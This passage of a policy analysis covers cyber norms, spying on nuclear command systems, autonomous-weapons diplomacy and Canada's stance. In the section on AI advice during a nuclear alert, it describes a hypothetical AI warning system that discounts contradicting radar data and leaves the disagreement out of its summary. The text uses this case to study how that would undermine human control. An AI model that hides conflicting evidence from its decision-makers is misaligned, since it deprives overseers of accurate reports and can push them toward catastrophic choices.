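Before the Mechanism first met, Meyer wrote that its creation "should not be underestimated" but that it suffered from an "accountability deficit". He wants it to adopt the Cyber Peer Review that ICT4Peace proposed in 2020. This proposal follows the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments regularly examine one another's human rights records. ICT4Peace has also asked governments to pledge publicly not to attack civilian critical infrastructure.

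Such a review would have to deal with operations that governments deny. American officials leaked details of Stuxnet in 2012, but neither the United States nor Israel has officially claimed it. Meyer concedes that accusations in the Global Mechanism would be hard to sustain, and that the accused could dismiss them as disinformation.

Governments do make accusations, however. The Canadian government says that Chinese actors compromised at least 20 of its agencies' networks over four years. But there is no body whose findings other states would accept, and a panel of rival governments is unlikely to become one. Peer review might work better for conduct that states cannot easily conceal, such as whether a government answers messages sent through the contact directory or prosecutes hackers who operate from its territory. This would encourage better habits, though it would catch few attackers.

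Cyber weapons are much easier to hide than missiles because a government can store and copy them without leaving anything for an inspector to count. The norms partly avoid this problem by restricting how states use these weapons rather than which ones they possess. But secret stockpiles are still dangerous. The NotPetya malware, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage to companies around the world in 2017, relied on a software flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use until someone stole and published it.

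Meyer is as critical of states' compliance as the sceptics are, and wrote in 2022 that the normative framework was "hemorrhaging". He still considers it a helpful reference and thinks publicity in the new forum may deter some operations. There is little evidence for deterrence. NotPetya spread two years after states had agreed on the norms, and the Security Council cannot act against a permanent member that uses its veto. But abandoning the norms would not make attackers easier to identify, and would deprive their victims of an agreed standard to cite.

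### Spying on nuclear command systems

In 2018 Meyer advised negotiators to restrain destructive operations first and leave espionage aside, because states are far less willing to limit it. This division is hard to maintain for the computer systems that control nuclear forces. An intruder must first break in, gain control of machines and stay hidden, whether the aim is to copy files or disable the system. Someone who broke in to spy can also use the same access later to do damage by sending a different command.

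A government that discovers an intruder cannot tell what the intruder is there to do. In a crisis, its leaders might fear that their orders would not reach their forces, or that a warning was false. They could take the system offline to clean it, but they would lose part of their ability to see or respond to an attack. They could put their forces on higher alert, which the other side might mistake for preparation to strike. At worst, they might decide to launch while they still could, even if the intruder had been sent only to gather information.

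Some arms control advocates have therefore called for a ban on all offensive cyber operations against nuclear forces. Meyer told the Hiroshima conference that the states able to implement such a ban had not taken it up. He did not say why, but three reasons seem likely. Nuclear-armed states want to know as much as possible about one another's arsenals. They could not verify the ban without opening their most secret networks to inspection, and a list of the systems it protected would be useful to an attacker.

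Even an unverified ban might reduce the danger if governments that meant to comply ordered their agencies to stay out. But any intrusion discovered afterwards would look more hostile, as with unannounced approaches to satellites.

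## Autonomous weapons, military AI and Canada's position

In the Hiroshima talk of November 2025, Meyer discussed artificial intelligence (AI) last, after space and cyberspace, and only briefly. The UN's discussions of military AI have mostly concerned conventional autonomous weapons, such as drones that pick their own targets. Meyer was speaking on a panel about nuclear weapons, and his main addition was that he doubts commanders who depend on AI for advice about those weapons are really in control, even when the decision is formally theirs.

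### Meyer on autonomous weapons

Meyer told the conference that the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had achieved little beyond a general affirmation that autonomous weapons need meaningful human control. Some states and campaigners, including the coalition Stop Killer Robots, had sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but states that wanted to exploit military AI had resisted. The CCW operates by consensus, so their resistance had held up the talks, and some frustrated governments were looking to the General Assembly.

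Meyer was only reporting here. He did not endorse a ban, or the main alternative, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. He also did not say that the talks should leave the CCW, though that view would be consistent with his other work, since he has long wanted to move the fissile material ban out of the Conference on Disarmament (CD). Meyer (2026), in *Requiem for a Treaty*, also complained that under consensus "the few can readily stymie the desires of the many", but that article is about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

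His other recent writing adds little on this subject. None of his titles in the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Recent publications by Canadian Pugwash members*, which covers mid-2025 to September 2026, mentions autonomous weapons or AI. The same is true of the posts on his CIPS author page, which go back to 2023. CIPS published two articles on military AI in October and November 2026, *Ensuring the Role of Humans in Military Applications of AI* and *Governing Military AI*, but whether Meyer wrote either is unconfirmed.

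### What counts as meaningful human control

Almost every government says people should keep control over the use of force, but governments disagree about how much control is enough. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, suggested three conditions for meaningful control. The people using a weapon should make informed, conscious decisions about its use. They should know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. And engineers should have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its users, so that those users can control it effectively.

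An ordinary military drone meets these conditions fairly easily, because a pilot controls it remotely and decides on each strike. A drone that circles an area for three hours and attacks any tank it recognises is harder to judge. Its operator makes a conscious decision at launch and may be very well trained, but does not know whether civilians will be next to the tank when the drone finds it. Some governments would say the operator has given up control. Others would accept the drone if the operator limited the area and the time and could call off the attack.

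A ban on all fully autonomous weapons would include this drone. The alternative, which diplomats call the two-track approach, would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) and regulate the rest. Negotiators would then have to decide whether to prohibit or regulate the drone.

The United States and Russia have argued in the CCW that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules apply to all weapons, so it would already be illegal to use an autonomous weapon that could not comply with them. Many states must also review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. On this argument, a ban could even lead to more deaths if it excluded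 weapons that identify targets more accurately than tired or frightened soldiers do. Armed forces also have a practical reason to want autonomy, because a drone that can finish an attack by itself still works after an enemy jams its radio link.

The argument is persuasive for a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, because civilians are rarely in the way and the crew can switch it off. It is much weaker for the circling drone. The law requires someone to weigh the likely harm to civilians, but does not specify how long before the strike they must do so or how much they must know. Two governments could apply the same rules in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. Each also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. A treaty could set limits on area, duration and type of target that other governments could at least discuss in public.

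Neither approach would cover much of the military AI already in use. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that American forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Other systems recommend courses of action to commanders. Since a person makes the final decision, these systems are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition. Governments and campaigners who discussed them at the UN in 2026 still worried that faster decisions would leave less time for judgement, making unintended escalation and civilian deaths more likely.

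### A vote in New York and a consensus in Geneva

On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution set up consultations in New York in 2025, open to every UN member, including those that have never joined the CCW.

In Geneva, the CCW's expert group had been working since 2023 on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair revised the group's draft, called the "rolling text", as the talks went on. The group was due to report to a CCW review conference in November 2026, which supporters of a treaty saw as the moment to begin negotiations. At a New York forum described in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and UN officials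 called for negotiations to begin. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then put a proposal to the conference.

According to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak language and pointed out that most countries had supported work towards a treaty. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, considered it a significant achievement but conceded that people could focus on its shortcomings.

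The word "elaborate" allows both readings. Diplomats sometimes use it to mean drafting a treaty, as the General Assembly did in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime. But the Assembly specified that the committee would produce a convention, and the CCW's members have not decided to produce one. A government that wants only a list of good practices can take part until 2028 without conceding anything and still block the final text.

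Procedure explains much of the difference between the two results, but the 166 votes do not show that 166 governments want a treaty. Governments gave up very little by voting in favour, as with the yearly resolution on space weapons. A resolution to start negotiations on a binding instrument would be a better test of support for a treaty. It would probably get fewer votes, though it could still pass.

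The Assembly also addressed military AI more broadly in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which asked states for their views and noted the need for safeguards, including "human judgment and control over the use of force". Meyer observed that this wording is as relevant to nuclear weapons as to conventional ones. A year later the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, as JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) records. The Security Council held debates on AI in 2023 and 2025 but passed no resolution on its use in war.

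The Netherlands and South Korea have also led a series of less formal summits on responsible military AI, which aim at good practice rather than a treaty. The largest military powers refused to sign even a voluntary declaration on military AI in February 2026. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert links the American attitude to the outlook of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

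### Advice from AI during a nuclear alert

Meyer ended his remarks on AI by asking whether people who rely on AI for information about what is happening can decide with real independence whether to use nuclear weapons, even if governments promise to leave that decision to people.

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are in a crisis, and one country's satellites detect heat that might come from three missile launches. An AI system combines the satellite data with radar readings and intelligence reports. It rates a submarine attack as probable and ranks immediate retaliation first among the options. If that assessment is right, the missiles will land in about twelve minutes. Officers need several of those minutes to reach the president and explain the situation, which leaves perhaps five for a decision.

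The radar has detected nothing. The system has discounted the radar data because it assesses that the enemy is jamming the radar, and its summary omits the disagreement. The president can refuse the system's advice but has no particular reason to. Anyone challenging the assessment would have to know that the radar data conflicted with it, find someone who could interpret the data, and finish the argument within five minutes. Whatever the president does, the government can truthfully say afterwards that a human made the decision.

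A confident warning can also mislead people who do not know how often the system is wrong. A system might detect 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks. If a real attack occurs once in 10 million checks, that system will produce about 100 false alarms for every true one. An officer told only that it is 99 per cent accurate might think an alarm was almost certainly real. An attack is more likely during a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be true, but nobody has the data to calculate by how much.

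The usual example of human judgement in such a situation is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human "in the loop" have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov had grounds for doubt that did not come from the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles it reported, and ground radar had not confirmed them. A system that merged the radar and satellite data, and supplied a plausible explanation for such a small attack, would have given him much less reason to doubt the warning.

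Specialists in Meyer's circle have reached the same conclusion. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, an account of a July 2026 meeting, warns that having a person in the loop is not enough if AI systems determine what information that person receives. In October Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, said "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain". Lederer (2026), in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, reports that UNIDIR was about to launch an international forum on the subject. Geiss also admitted that it is hard to assess how close machines are to acting outside human control.

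AI could also make false alarms less common. In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, and a better system might have recognised the error. The danger in the example comes mainly from how the system presents its conclusion and how little time the president has. It would help to show officers the radar and satellite readings separately and to have a second team assess them without AI. A policy of not retaliating until a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack would help more, because it would remove the five-minute deadline, but governments that fear losing their missiles or leaders in a first strike would be reluctant to adopt it.

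### A joint statement by the nuclear powers

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the most prominent pledge on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Meyer acknowledges that the value of such declarations is debatable, especially now that Biden has left office, but he thinks they put the issue on the international agenda and may encourage others to follow. He would welcome a similar statement from all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

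This is Meyer's clearest proposal on military AI. It needs only the agreement of five governments, not a treaty or a UN forum, and several of the five have already made the commitment. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the NPT's members that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. China made its pledge in 2024, so Russia is the main government left to persuade.

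The five have issued joint statements before. In January 2022 they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and within weeks Russia had invaded Ukraine and was making nuclear threats. Another reason for caution is Meyer's account of the 2026 NPT conference, at which, he says, the five consistently diluted or deleted commitments that other states had proposed. For instance, they replaced a requirement to report on disarmament with language welcoming whatever information they chose to provide.

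A statement modelled on the one by Biden and Xi would also leave Meyer's question about agency unanswered, since it covers the decision but not the advice behind it. The three Western powers' pledge comes closer because the word "informing" extends human control to the preparation of that advice, but each government can still decide what such control involves. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly objects that the principle of human control has no agreed definition or means of accountability, and that the nuclear powers have not held sustained discussions on how to apply it.

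### Canada's policy since 2019

Canada's government briefly had a policy of seeking a ban. In December 2019 the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, received a mandate letter instructing him to "advance international efforts to ban" the development and use of fully autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* welcomed this as a chance for Canada to lead after five years as more an observer than a participant in the CCW. Project Ploughshares had previously placed Canada with France and the Netherlands, which thought it too early to discuss a ban, according to its article *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy priority*.

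The instruction passed to the next minister, Marc Garneau, but apparently not to Mélanie Joly, who took over in October 2021. Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* blames a lack of consistent political will and says that neither Champagne nor Garneau carried out the instruction. In March 2022 Canada joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices. Ploughshares objected that the principles appeared voluntary and that talk of good practice implied accepting the weapons.

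By 2024 Canada supported the two-track approach of combining prohibitions with regulation. In a submission to the UN that year, it welcomed an earlier General Assembly resolution's support for this approach and emphasis on humanitarian law. The approach is narrower in aim than the 2019 letter because it would allow some fully autonomous weapons. It also does not specify what Canada considers adequate control. In its 2017 defence policy, Canada promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, and Project Ploughshares' *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* asked the government to explain what that meant.

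The submission also gives a reason for staying in Geneva. It urges the CCW's expert group to take full account of the Assembly's resolution, and quotes the resolution's description of the group as the "central and unique forum" for the subject. Like the CD, the CCW includes the major military powers. On fissile material, however, Meyer reported in June 2026 that the Canadian government had "finally acknowledged" the need to look beyond the CD.

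Canada's alliance with the United States is probably another reason for its caution. Canadian forces train and fight alongside American ones, and a treaty that Canada joined without the United States could complicate joint operations. But Canada hosted the signing of the landmine ban in 1997, which the United States did not join, and the two countries have continued to fight together.

In Hiroshima, Meyer did not mention Canada's policy on autonomous weapons, though he has often criticised the country for timidity on space and nuclear weapons. Other Canadians have criticised that policy. Project Ploughshares' *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?* calls the government's lack of engagement frustrating, because the country has academics, human rights researchers and companies that want to take part. In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Martin (2026)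 finds Canada's ambiguity in the CCW understandable, but argues that Canada should now support negotiations on the rolling text, whose substance is already close to its stated positions. By his count, the number of states backing the text had grown from 42 to more than 70.

Martin published the brief in July 2026, four months before the review conference. Canada was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations there. His advice still applies to the extended talks, where Canada could support a binding agreement without leaving its preferred forum.
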